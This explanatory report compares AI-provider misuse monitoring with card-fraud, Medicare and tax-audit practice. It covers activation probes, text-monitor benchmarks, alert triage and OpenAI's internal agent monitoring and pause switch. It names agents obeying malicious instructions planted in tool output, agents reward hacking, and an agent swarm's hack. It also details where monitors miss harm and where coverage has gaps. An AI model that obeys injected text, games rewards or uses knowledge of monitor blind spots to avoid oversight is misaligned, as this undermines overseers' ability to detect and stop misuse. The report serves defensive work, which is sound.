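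Full investigations are far more expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack of the AI-hosting site Hugging Face involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on API credits, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, investigating 10,089 alerts would cost about $3 million a day. An ordinary alert should cost much less, because METR also had to analyse about 1.2 million file fragments, but no provider could afford to investigate every alert this way.

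### Using the model's own activations as a cheap check

A first check can take very little compute if it reuses the main model's computations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion, and scores how likely each token is to be part of a cyberattack.

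The researchers trained the probe on about 52,000 conversations, mostly records of agents at work. They had a language model split each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and label each one harmful or harmless. They then tested the probe on 6,282 other conversations, 2,828 of which contained harm. For the main test, they set the alert threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

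At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text instead, caught 72.7%. But reviewers usually need to know which tasks to open, and when Alfano and colleagues counted whole conversations, the gap almost disappeared. The probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage was in locating the harm within a conversation. At a stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the probe had a clear lead on whole conversations too, catching 80.2% of the harmful ones compared with Kimi K3's 64.9%. It flagged 0.98% of harmless test conversations, which is close to the false positive rate of the invented provider's classifier, but its recall was lower than that classifier's.

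Results also varied greatly with the type of traffic. The table gives the probe's results at both settings. Gray Swan and Handshake are companies that supplied test material.

| Conversations | Harmful ones caught (strict / loose) | Harmless ones flagged (strict / loose) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated misuse and harmless security work | 92.1% / 97.8% | 0.2% / 2.5% |
| Records from deployed models | 72.7% / 92.5% | 1.3% / 6.9% |
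| Gray Swan's agent tasks | 77.0% / 89.8% | 1.8% / 19.3% |
| Handshake's single-turn security conversations | 93.2% / 98.1% | 3.6% / 9.6% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | Not applicable | 0.09% / 0.56% |

At the loose setting, the same probe flagged harmless Gray Swan tasks about 34 times as often as ordinary coding sessions, so a provider's false positive rate depends heavily on what its customers do.

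By a standard rule of thumb, the probe does about one calculation for every 67,000 that Beam does. It slows Beam by more than that ratio, however, because Beam's answers have to wait for the probe's scores. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown with 64 simultaneous users on four Nvidia B300 chips. When the probe shared a chip with Beam, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth chip to itself, output fell by only 0.6%, but this took a quarter more hardware, so sharing is cheaper per answer.

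Because the probe scores each token as it comes, it can raise an alert while a task is still running. In 66% of the harmful test conversations, its first alert came during or before the first harmful chunk. In 28% it came later, and in 6% the probe raised no alert. A late alert is still useful to a reviewer, but it can't prevent the first harmful step.

These results come from the probe's developers, who relied on labels from a language model. They read some of the chunks in harmful conversations that the probe had flagged but the language model had labelled harmless. Many appeared to be harmful, so some of the false alarms may be labelling errors. The probe covers only cyber misuse and works only with Beam, so a provider with several models and many kinds of prohibited use would need to train more probes.

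### What a costlier check adds

A language model that reads the text can check any other model's work against any written policy, but it costs more to run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 text monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of agents using tools. In some transcripts, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking requests. In others, the agent obeys a malicious instruction in text returned by a tool, such as an email. The rest are harmless or show the agent refusing.

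Each monitor scored the transcripts step by step. The researchers then calculated its recall at the most sensitive threshold that flagged no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model.

| What the monitor judges | What it reads | Recall, harm spread over requests | Recall, malicious tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | That message only | 78% | 82% |
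| The overall intent of the conversation | Everything so far, at every message | 96% | No setting within the 10% limit |
| The agent's latest action | Everything so far, at every agent message | 94% | 99.7% |
| Quotes that a first call picks out | Everything so far, then the quotes | 93% | 99.5% |

The monitor that scored overall intent failed on malicious tool output because the harmless transcripts contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones. The agent had ignored the instructions in the harmless transcripts, but the monitor still gave 63% of them the highest possible score. Prompting it to score the agent's action instead fixed the problem at little extra cost.

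A 10% limit is loose and would mean 100,000 false alerts a day for the invented provider. The limit couldn't be much tighter, because the monitors gave top scores to too many harmless transcripts. At 2%, Pramod and colleagues found no usable setting for five of the six combinations of their three main monitors with the two types of misuse. These monitors would therefore be poor first checks, though they could work as second checks on far fewer tasks.

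The benchmark's cost formula has two parts. The first is the number of tokens the monitor reads, multiplied by the input price. The second is the number it writes, multiplied by the output price and by the number of times it repeats each judgement (five, for most of the models tested). Rereading makes the first part grow quickly. In an agent run of 40 messages, each 1,000 tokens long, a monitor that reads each message once reads 40,000 tokens. One that rereads the run so far at each new message reads 820,000, although caching makes the repeated text cheaper.

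Having the monitor reason at length before it gives a score raises the cost of its output. In tests of four prompts, this multiplied Gemma 4's output by 49 to 80 and made it slightly more accurate as a monitor. It multiplied the output of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 by 38 to 113 and made it slightly less accurate with every prompt. With one prompt, Qwen3.6's output rose from 156 tokens per transcript to 17,577. At the list price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, output of that length would cost about $880,000 a day for all of the hypothetical provider's tasks, or about $9,000 for the 10,089 alerts alone.

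Using a smaller model also saves money, but it reduces accuracy more. With the prompt about the agent's latest action, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters caught 95% of cases where the harm was spread across requests, while a version with 2 billion parameters caught 78%. For cases with malicious tool output, the figures were 99.8% and 46%.

Monitors also flag some conversations in which no harm occurs. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts and edited the copies so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies on most models, because of something earlier in the conversation. A provider may want to know which customers make such requests, but reviewing these alerts takes time that could go to harm that did occur.

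One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and made up all the tool outputs in the benchmark, so real traffic may give different results. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study of real agent logs in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score on its task. The models also raised three false alarms for every two real catches. The test included many cases of cheating, and the ratio would be worse where cheating is rarer.

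### When one customer fills the queue

Suppose one of the hypothetical provider's ten large customers sells security testing. With the owners' permission, its agents probe companies' systems for weaknesses, so its 80,000 daily tasks look like attacks. If the lightweight classifier flags 20% of them, this customer alone produces 16,000 alerts a day. That rate is plausible because the Reflection probe flagged about the same share of harmless Gray Swan tasks at its loose setting, but that figure comes from few conversations and has a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

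The other customers together produce about 9,300 alerts, including the 90 true ones. The security tester sends 8% of the traffic but produces 63% of the alerts in the queue. Reviewers who read 1,000 random alerts a day now find fewer than four harmful tasks instead of nine. The tester has done nothing wrong, but its alerts make misuse by other customers harder to find. Fraud investigators at banks also get more alerts than they can handle and must choose which to drop.

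One remedy is to group alerts that come from the same workflow. If the security tester runs four workflows, reviewers can treat the 16,000 alerts as four cases and read five tasks from each, for a total of 20 reviews. But if ten of the 16,000 tasks were aimed at a company that never agreed to a test, 20 random reviews would have only about a 1% chance of including one of them. The provider could reduce the risk of missing such tasks by also grouping them by target, so that each new target creates a new case and the reviewer can ask the customer to show that the target's owner agreed to the test.

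The provider could also raise the alert threshold for this customer. On the Gray Swan tasks, moving the probe from its loose setting to its strict one cut the share of harmless tasks it flagged from 19.3% to 1.8%. For the security tester, that would mean about 1,400 false alerts a day rather than about 15,400. But the share of harmful tasks the probe missed rose from 10% to 23%, so the provider would miss more harmful tasks from a customer whose agents are equipped to break into systems. If it also based the threshold on the customer's past traffic, a customer that had misused the model from the start would look normal.

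The provider could also cap the number of reviews per workflow, say at 50 a day. The security tester's four workflows would then take 200 reviews, and reviewers could use the other 800 on everyone else's alerts, where they would find about eight harmful tasks a day, nearly as many as before. But they would see only one in 80 of the security tester's alerts, and that share would shrink as the customer grew. A cap can also hide a sudden change, because reviewers still see 50 alerts from a workflow if an agent malfunctions and the total doubles overnight. The provider therefore needs to track the number of alerts as well, and to investigate when it jumps.

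Grouping alerts with a cap is probably the better default. Both leave the remaining alerts on record, where the provider is allowed to store them, so reviewers can return to them if they later find a problem. A higher threshold makes more sense after the provider has verified what the customer does and reviewed a good sample of its work.

### Clio and the minimum number of accounts

Classifiers look for harms that somebody has already thought of. To notice other uses, a provider can summarise its traffic in aggregate. An early method was Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. Analysts can then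 see what people use Claude for without reading the conversations.

With Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also compared Clio's groups of conversations with its classifiers' alerts to find harmless topics that the classifiers flagged too often, such as ordinary programming questions about security and networks. This comparison would help a provider recognise a problem like the security tester's.

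But when traffic is concentrated, the minimum number of accounts can exclude a large customer's work. Suppose that a large customer runs four unusual workflows of 20,000 tasks a day each. Each workflow forms its own group with only one account, so Clio drops all four. A group of 20,000 similar tasks from 1,000 small customers would easily pass. If all ten large customers did work that nobody else did, the rule would hide 80% of the provider's traffic from its analysts.

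The rule can also fail to protect a large customer's privacy. Suppose 20 small customers run a workflow similar to the large customer's and send 20 tasks a day each. The combined group has 21 accounts, but 98% of its tasks come from the large customer. If 21 accounts are enough to pass, analysts will see a description mostly of that one company's work.

The minimum number of accounts per group makes sense for a chat app, where an account usually belongs to one person. For business customers, a provider could send descriptions of single-account groups to a small safety team instead of dropping them. It could also count end users rather than accounts, but many automated workflows have no end users. Anthropic ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations and restricted the results to authorised staff. It left out certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention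 agreements, so some large customers may have been missing from those results too.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

The provider is itself a large automated user. Its staff use agents to write code and run experiments. No outside privacy contract covers this work, and the provider can store and read everything the agents do. OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it monitors its own agents.

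According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents normally covered whole conversations, including the agents' reasoning and tool use, and missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or other model run that involved tools. The two statements are compatible if the 0.1% refers only to coding agents, because a company can monitor almost all of one type of traffic and still have large gaps elsewhere.

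After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its mandatory monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For the more capable Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. These rules depend on what a model can do and what it can access, regardless of how many tasks it runs.

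OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages of monitoring: activation probes, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and a response by people. The probes run on every token the monitored model produces. IT Brief UK reports that even without a privacy contract, staff see only the interactions that appear problematic.

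In August, OpenAI estimated that all this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The Reflection probe used far less when it shared a chip, presumably because the later stages run large models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

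OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the activity seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. To carry out a pause, OpenAI built a central switch for all its research workloads. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause, and output also stops if the switch itself fails.

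The 35 seconds cover only the last step, so if the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, a model could keep working for about an hour after the monitoring first picked up a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. For at least one kind of problem, OpenAI doesn't wait for people. In research, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

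OpenAI can reasonably pause work whenever its staff are unsure, because a mistaken pause mainly delays its own research. The same rule would be much harder on customers. If one in 1,000 of the security tester's 16,000 daily alerts reached the highest priority, that customer would face 16 possible shutdowns a day.

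## Card and Medicare fraud: what a limited number of investigators find

Card companies and public health insurers have long searched for rare fraud in huge, uneven sets of records, with enough investigators to check only a fraction of them. Card companies have learned to rank alerts and to cope with evidence that arrives late. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, resembles an AI provider with a few huge customers more closely than card companies do, because it pays organisations of very different sizes.

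### The daily cycle of card checks

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) describe a typical system, based on their industrial partner's. When someone pays by card, software checks things like the PIN and the spending limit within milliseconds, and simple rules block payments that are clearly fraudulent. The system approves the rest, then adds information about the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the location of the last purchase, and a classifier scores how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. Investigators phone the holders of the highest-scoring cards. If they confirm a fraud, they block the card and check its other recent payments. At the end of the day, the company retrains the classifier using the investigators' findings.

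Most payments never lead to a call. Customers dispute some of them later, and after a set time the company assumes the undisputed ones were genuine. The classifier therefore learns from a few fresh labels from investigators and many more that are days or weeks old.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested this process on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. The larger of their two datasets averages about 180,000 payments a day, and they assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day.

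With so few checks, the company mainly needs the top of the ranking to be right. The researchers measured precision among the top alerts, which is the share of checked cards that turn out to be fraudulent. They counted cards rather than payments because one call settles all of a card's recent payments. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 fraudulent ones, precision is 40%. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the highest possible precision was 50%, so the system achieved 80% of the maximum. A card company can calculate that percentage of the maximum once the disputes have come in.

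### Checked cases are a biased sample

Investigators check only payments that the classifier flags as suspicious, so their findings don't represent ordinary payments. A classifier that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained only on checked cases produced better top alerts than one trained only on the older labels, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments. Training the two classifiers separately and averaging their scores produced the best top alerts.

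The researchers also tried to correct the bias by giving less weight to payments more likely to be selected for checking, much as Horvitz-Thompson weighting does. Precision fell, because the payments most likely to be selected were also the most likely to be fraudulent. The same correction worked when they drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500, so that selection depended on the amount rather than on how suspicious a payment looked.

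An AI provider that retrains its screening on review results would face the same problem. In the earlier example, reviewers found about nine of the day's 100 harmful tasks. If the provider followed the card companies and eventually labelled everything else harmless, the other 91 or so would enter the training data with the wrong label. The provider would do better to leave unreviewed tasks unlabelled.

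Random checks would give a fairer sample, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubted that investigators would carry them out, since each check on an ordinary payment leaves a riskier one unchecked. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) instead treats choosing which cards to check as part of training the classifier, because the new labels from those checks help it keep up with changes in fraud.

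### How late the evidence arrives

Payment companies' models have improved since then. Visa's researchers described a large model of payment records in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), and *FAA Framework* (2025) proposes using language models to gather and summarise evidence for investigators. But labels still arrive slowly. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that on one real system, only 1% of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days.

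Mastercard researchers Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report longer delays, with the labels that models learn from often arriving one to six months after the model's prediction. During this "blind period", a model can get worse without anyone noticing, so they built a tool called PRODEM to estimate the decline before the labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that PRODEM's monthly estimates are too coarse for decisions that companies must make daily or weekly.

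Some fraud labels never arrive. According to *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), a fraud appears in the data only after the payment goes through, someone reports it, and enough time passes. Nobody disputes a blocked payment, so the company can't learn from disputes whether the block was right. Even when a label does arrive, it may be wrong.

Ant International, a payments company, took this into account in a live test described in *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026). From June to October 2026, the company randomly divided about 28 million payments among three arms. For one business, the researchers separated scoring from intervention, because blocked payments can't lead to chargebacks (reversals of disputed payments). In the second stage, each arm made real decisions but could intervene in only 0.5% of payments. The researchers counted chargebacks reported by October 25, so chargebacks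 on the latest payments had to be reported within 11 days to be included.

A good detection system can also look inaccurate when fraud is labeled late. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) tested a method that raises alerts about merchants instead of individual users. On one day it flagged seven merchants with 466 suspicious users. Only 81 of those users were known fraudsters, so the method's precision seemed to be about 17%. The researchers then checked 20 of the other 385 users. The platform had since deactivated all 20 accounts, with case notes that pointed to payment fraud. The researchers estimate true precision at 87% or higher. Analysts could review the seven merchants within minutes, which supports grouping an AI provider's alerts by workflow or customer.

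### How fresh random checks need to be

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a rule for when a company has enough recent evidence to let software approve or block payments without a person. The company audits a random share of payments, calculates an upper limit on the software's error rate, and adds an allowance for how much the rate may have changed since the audits. If the total is below the company's chosen maximum, the software can act alone. Otherwise, people keep making those decisions.

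When the audits find no errors, Deng's formula for a single test gives the rule of three, so 300 clean audits rule out an error rate above about 1%. If the audits are 30 days old on average and the company allows for the rate to have risen by 0.01 percentage points a day, the limit rises to 1.3%. In practice the method needs more audits than this, because it has to hold for every threshold and date the company tests.

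The allowance is a judgement that data can't replace. Deng proves that no rule can guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about recent payments whose labels haven't arrived. An AI provider has the same problem when it relies on last month's clean reviews of a customer whose agents changed last week.

Deng tested the method on three datasets, using simulated audits and making no allowance for change. Software could make 67–84% of the decisions, but people still had to review 24–46% of payments, including audits of some automated decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many used up the time it was meant to save.

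### Ranking alerts by expected loss

A likely fraud of $5 may matter less than a possible fraud of $5,000. A company can approximate the expected loss from a payment by multiplying the amount by the classifier's score, which serves as an estimate of the probability of fraud.

In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) compared ways of ranking about 118,000 real online payments, of which 3.4% were fraudulent. The table shows the share of fraudulent money in the top 1% of alerts. It also gives average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the whole ranking places fraudulent payments above genuine ones.

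| Alerts ranked by | Fraudulent dollars caught | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 18.8% | 0.55 |
| Score × square root of amount | 33.5% | 0.46 |
| Score × amount | 38.4% | 0.31 |

Multiplying the fraud score by the payment amount doubled the fraudulent money caught, but investigators would have had many more false alarms about large payments. The share of flagged dollars that were fraudulent fell from 89% to 33%. Multiplying by the square root of the amount gave most of the increase in fraudulent money caught, with fewer false alarms. On a synthetic dataset where fraud was easier to spot, the score alone caught 99% of the fraudulent money, so multiplying by the amount could add little.

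Ranking by amount alone had an average precision of 0.04 on the real payments, barely better than a random order. The amount is a poor sign of fraud, though it is useful for deciding which suspicious payments to check first. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also warned that methods that weight errors by amount can produce many false alarms, and that investigators may start to ignore alerts when too many are false.

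### Large billers in Medicare

Medicare spending is concentrated in some places, and Medicare fraud is even more concentrated. *Medicare Home Health Fraud* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026) studies agencies that care for patients at home. Federal strike forces worked in nine of the country's 94 judicial districts, which had 40% of home health spending in 2008 but 65% of the fraudulent spending. Fraudulent agencies billed about $520 million, or 3.4% of all home health spending. Their share was about 5.5% in the nine districts and 2% elsewhere, so dividing investigators by spending alone would have put too few in those nine districts.

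Because nobody knows the true amount of fraud, Einav and colleagues counted an agency as fraudulent if a strike force had prosecuted it. They trained a model on those cases to estimate which agencies strike forces would have prosecuted elsewhere. The estimate therefore leaves out any fraud the strike forces would have missed.

Large billers are sometimes the problem. TechTarget's *Medical supply companies banned in $3.4B fraud takedown* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government cut off eleven medical supply companies, which it suspected of fraudulent, wasteful or abusive billing, from payments under Medicare's private plans and drug coverage. If all of the $3.4 billion in the headline relates to those companies, it averages about $310 million each.

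Other cases involve many smaller sums. The Justice Department's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) reports charges involving more than $6.5 billion in allegedly false claims, or about $14 million per defendant. The defendants are people, not billing companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Still, a search limited to the very largest billers would probably have missed many of these schemes.

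A large share of the fraud does not imply a high rate of fraud, either. *Corporations, Not Immigrants, Are Responsible for Vast Majority of Healthcare Fraud* (Washington, 2026) bases the claim in its title on an inspector general's report. But if corporations also do most of the billing, they could account for most of the fraud while being no more likely to commit it than anyone else.

Who is allowed to bill may matter as much as how much they bill. The inspector general found that Medicare and its private insurers don't screen equipment suppliers well enough, especially those not enrolled in Medicare (Wicklund, 2026, *OIG urges crackdown on equipment suppliers in Medicare Advantage*). The equivalent for an AI provider would be checking who customers are when they open an account, before there is any traffic to review.

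### Comparing hospitals with their peers

Total billing is an especially poor guide to hospital fraud, because a big hospital bills a lot just by treating many patients. Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, infer from a 2023 interview that the Justice Department relied on simple methods, such as sorting by total billing and looking for outliers. Such methods can expose a doctor who orders more of one genetic test than almost anyone else in the country, but they are less likely to expose a hospital that exaggerates ordinary diagnoses.

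Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount per stay, based on a billing code that depends on the diagnoses and procedures the hospital records. A hospital can therefore earn more by recording patients as sicker than they are, which is known as upcoding.

Shekhar and colleagues looked for signs of this in 7.3 million claims from 2,207 hospitals in 2017, worth $80 billion. They didn't train their method on known frauds, because past enforcement was uneven and new frauds may look different. Instead, they grouped each hospital with peers that offered similar services or treated patients with similar chronic conditions. They then calculated

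excess spending per stay = sum over all codes of price × (hospital's share − peers' share)

where a share is the proportion of stays billed under that code. Suppose a hospital bills 30% of its stays at $15,000 and 70% at $10,000, while its peers bill 10% and 90%. The hospital's excess is 0.2 × $15,000 − 0.2 × $10,000, or $1,000 per stay. Because the formula uses shares, treating more patients doesn't raise a hospital's score.

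The researchers combined this with two other methods. One looked for unusual patterns among more than 40,000 diagnosis and procedure codes, and the other compared patients' actual costs with the costs predicted from their medical history. Together, the methods produced eight rankings, which the researchers merged through a voting procedure.

To test the result, the researchers checked which hospitals had ever appeared in Justice Department press releases about Medicare fraud cases. About one in 12 had, so 50 hospitals picked at random would include about four. The 50 most suspicious hospitals included 21, or 4.9 times the random rate. Across the whole ranking, the advantage averaged about twofold. In separate tests, the top 50 had 3 times the random rate when patients with private Medicare plans were excluded, and 1.4 times when only emergency room claims were used.

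An earlier version of the study, *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022), reported an eightfold gain over random checks. Its top 50 also included 21 named hospitals, but only one in 20 hospitals in its larger sample had been named, so the same number of hits produced a larger gain. An AI provider that compares two screening methods by their gain over random checks should test both on the same traffic.

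The press releases are also an imperfect test. Some of the 29 other hospitals may have committed fraud that nobody prosecuted. But the researchers matched partial names, so a hospital could count as named because of a case against another hospital in its chain. The hospitals they ranked as most suspicious also had more patients than average, and larger hospitals may be more likely to be prosecuted.

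Being unusual isn't proof of wrongdoing either. The Cleveland Clinic ranked first in the earlier version, with an estimated excess of almost $30,000 per visit, but Shekhar and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of fraud, and that the hospital might perform more specialised procedures. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found more than 500 home health agencies and 4,500 doctors that differed from their peers in several ways common in fraud cases, but noted that this didn't show they had done anything wrong.

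### Comparing AI customers with their peers and their past

An AI provider could use the same formula, with types of task in place of billing codes and potential harm in place of prices. Suppose one of the invented provider's large customers answers support emails and sends 80,000 tasks a day. At similar companies, 0.1% of tasks run commands on remote servers, so the provider would expect 80 such tasks a day from this customer, but it sees 2,400, or 3%. The customer may have launched a new product, but those 2,400 tasks are a better place to start than a random sample of its emails.

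Because the comparison uses shares, small customers can serve as peers for a large one. However, Shekhar and colleagues' formula gives more weight to peers with more claims. For this provider, it would count one peer with 80,000 tasks a day as much as 4,000 equally similar peers with 20 each. If that large peer were misusing the model, its misuse would look normal, making its honest peers look unusual. Equal weights would prevent this, but one task is 5% of a small customer's day, so small customers' shares vary widely from day to day. A reasonable compromise would be to cap any one peer's weight and average the small customers' shares over several weeks.

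Some large customers may have no real peers. The earlier version of the hospital study excluded hospitals with fewer than five peers from its comparison, and an AI provider with ten large customers in different industries might have to exclude most of them. The provider can instead compare each of those customers with its own past, as card companies check every payment against the cardholder's history. This is worth doing even for customers that have peers, because misuse common to all of them won't stand out in a peer comparison.

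Some warning signs of Medicare fraud don't apply to automated customers. Einav and colleagues found that fraudulent home health agencies tended to have unusually uniform patterns of care. Patients differ, so identical care suggests that an agency is billing from a template. Automated customers send near-identical tasks all day for good reasons, so uniformity in their traffic is very weak evidence of misuse.

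All these comparisons favour what is unusual, so the provider still needs its random checks to find harm that looks ordinary.

### When nobody complains

Card companies learn about most of their mistakes because cardholders who see a strange payment complain to get their money back. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email may report it to the police or a bank, but probably doesn't know that an AI model wrote it, let alone which one. If a model helps a user plan an attack, there may be no victim yet. An AI provider therefore can't assume that a task was harmless just because nobody has complained after a month.

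Calling the account holder is also less useful to an AI provider than to a card issuer. In card fraud, the cardholder is usually the victim and can quickly confirm whether a charge is theirs. An AI customer may have had its key stolen, but it may also be misusing the model itself, and a call would then warn it and give it a chance to invent an explanation.

Medicare is a closer match, because the organisation that sends the bill may be the one committing the fraud, and patients may not notice. Insiders report some of the fraud that patients miss. Shekhar and colleagues found that, of 449 Justice Department press releases that mentioned hospitals, 55% contained the word "whistleblower" and only 3% contained "data". AI providers could give the staff of their large customers a way to report misuse. That wouldn't help with small fraudulent accounts, where everyone involved may be in on the scheme.

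A card company also knows how much each disputed payment was worth, while AI providers have no agreed measure of the harm from a phishing email or from help with a cyberattack. Suppose one alert has a 90% chance of being spam and another has a 2% chance of being a cyberattack. If the provider counts the harm from spam as 1 and considers an attack 100 times as bad, the possible attack ranks first, with an expected harm of 2 compared with 0.9. If it considers an attack only ten times as bad, the attack's expected harm falls to 0.2 and the spam ranks first.

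The provider could set aside a fixed number of reviews for each type of harm and rank alerts by probability within each type, so that it would not have to compare every pair of alerts. It would still have to decide how many reviews each type gets, but people can debate and revise that decision more easily than the weights in a scoring formula.

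## Tax audits: finding cheating and measuring it with the same audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, audits people and companies it suspects of underpaying. It also audits a small random sample of individuals to measure how much people underpay in general. It publishes how often it audits companies of each size.

### How audit rates rise with size

The table shows the share of corporations the IRS audited, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026). The normal three-year limit has passed only for tax year 2021 and earlier, so the rates for later years could still rise a good deal.

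| Corporation's assets | Audited, tax year 2015 | Audited, tax year 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| $10 million to $50 million | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| $100 million to $250 million | 15.0% | 3.5% |
| $250 million to $500 million | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 29.8% | 5.7% |
| $5 billion to $20 billion | 43.9% | 18.5% |
| $20 billion or more | 71.6% | 35.9% |

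A corporation with $20 billion in assets is 4,000 times the size of one with $5 million, the same ratio as between the invented provider's large and small customers. For 2021, the IRS was more than 70 times as likely to audit the larger corporation, close to the 63 times the square-root rule gives. Audits of huge companies presumably take more staff time too, so the IRS's effort probably rises faster with size than its audit rates do.

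The largest corporations also account for most of the extra tax that IRS auditors recommend in corporate audits. In fiscal 2025, the IRS closed 281 audits of corporations with at least $20 billion in assets. These were less than 4% of its corporate audits, but auditors recommended $8.6 billion in extra tax from them, or 72% of the corporate total. The companies did not agree to $7.4 billion of that, so the IRS may collect much less.

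Audits of medium-sized corporations more often end with no change in the tax. Among completed audits for tax year 2015, about 18% in the top size group ended this way, compared with about 45% for corporations with $10 million to $50 million in assets. The Treasury's inspector general for tax criticised how the IRS chooses large cases in *The Large Case Examination Selection Method Consistently Results in High No-Change Rates* (2020).

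The IRS used to audit the very largest companies continuously. Starting with returns filed on 2017 forms, its Large Corporate Compliance (LCC) program replaced that approach and uses data analysis to choose which large companies to audit. This change may explain part of the fall in the top group's audit rate, but the IRS also had fewer resources for audits. The IRS manual now lists higher audit rates for the largest corporations as a goal.

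The audit rate for the top group halved between 2015 and 2021, while the rate for corporations with $250 million to $500 million fell by about 94%. Those corporations are now less likely to be audited than companies half their size. An AI provider that protects reviews of its top ten customers when money is short could leave a similar gap among the customers just below them.

The more recent staff cuts can explain little of this fall. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026) puts examination and collection staff at 29,722, down from 38,991. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* reports a 35% drop in revenue from audits that year. The effect of the cuts on audit rates will become clear only as the time limits for auditing tax years 2022 and 2023 pass.

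Individual audit rates don't rise steadily with income. For tax year 2021, the IRS audited 0.5% of people with incomes below $25,000, 0.2% of those between $50,000 and $500,000, and 6.6% of those with $10 million or more. Many low earners claim a tax credit that the IRS can check cheaply by mail, and 81% of all audits it closed in fiscal 2025 were done by mail. The number of audits is therefore a poor measure of how closely the IRS examines a group.

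### Random research audits

The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program, which Henderson, Chugg and colleagues describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study they carried out with the agency. The IRS sorts individual tax returns into groups by income and type, draws a random sample from each, and checks the chosen returns almost line by line. It uses the results to train the formula that selects ordinary audits and to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time.

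Random audits bring in less revenue than targeted ones would. The 14,357 research audits for 2014 found an average of about $5,000 in unpaid tax, while all individual audits for tax year 2015 averaged about $10,000. By that rough comparison, a year of research audits cost about $70 million in lost revenue, or less than 1% of the $8.8 billion in extra tax that auditors recommended for individuals. The true cost could be higher because line-by-line audits take longer, or lower because the IRS has presumably already audited the most promising targets.

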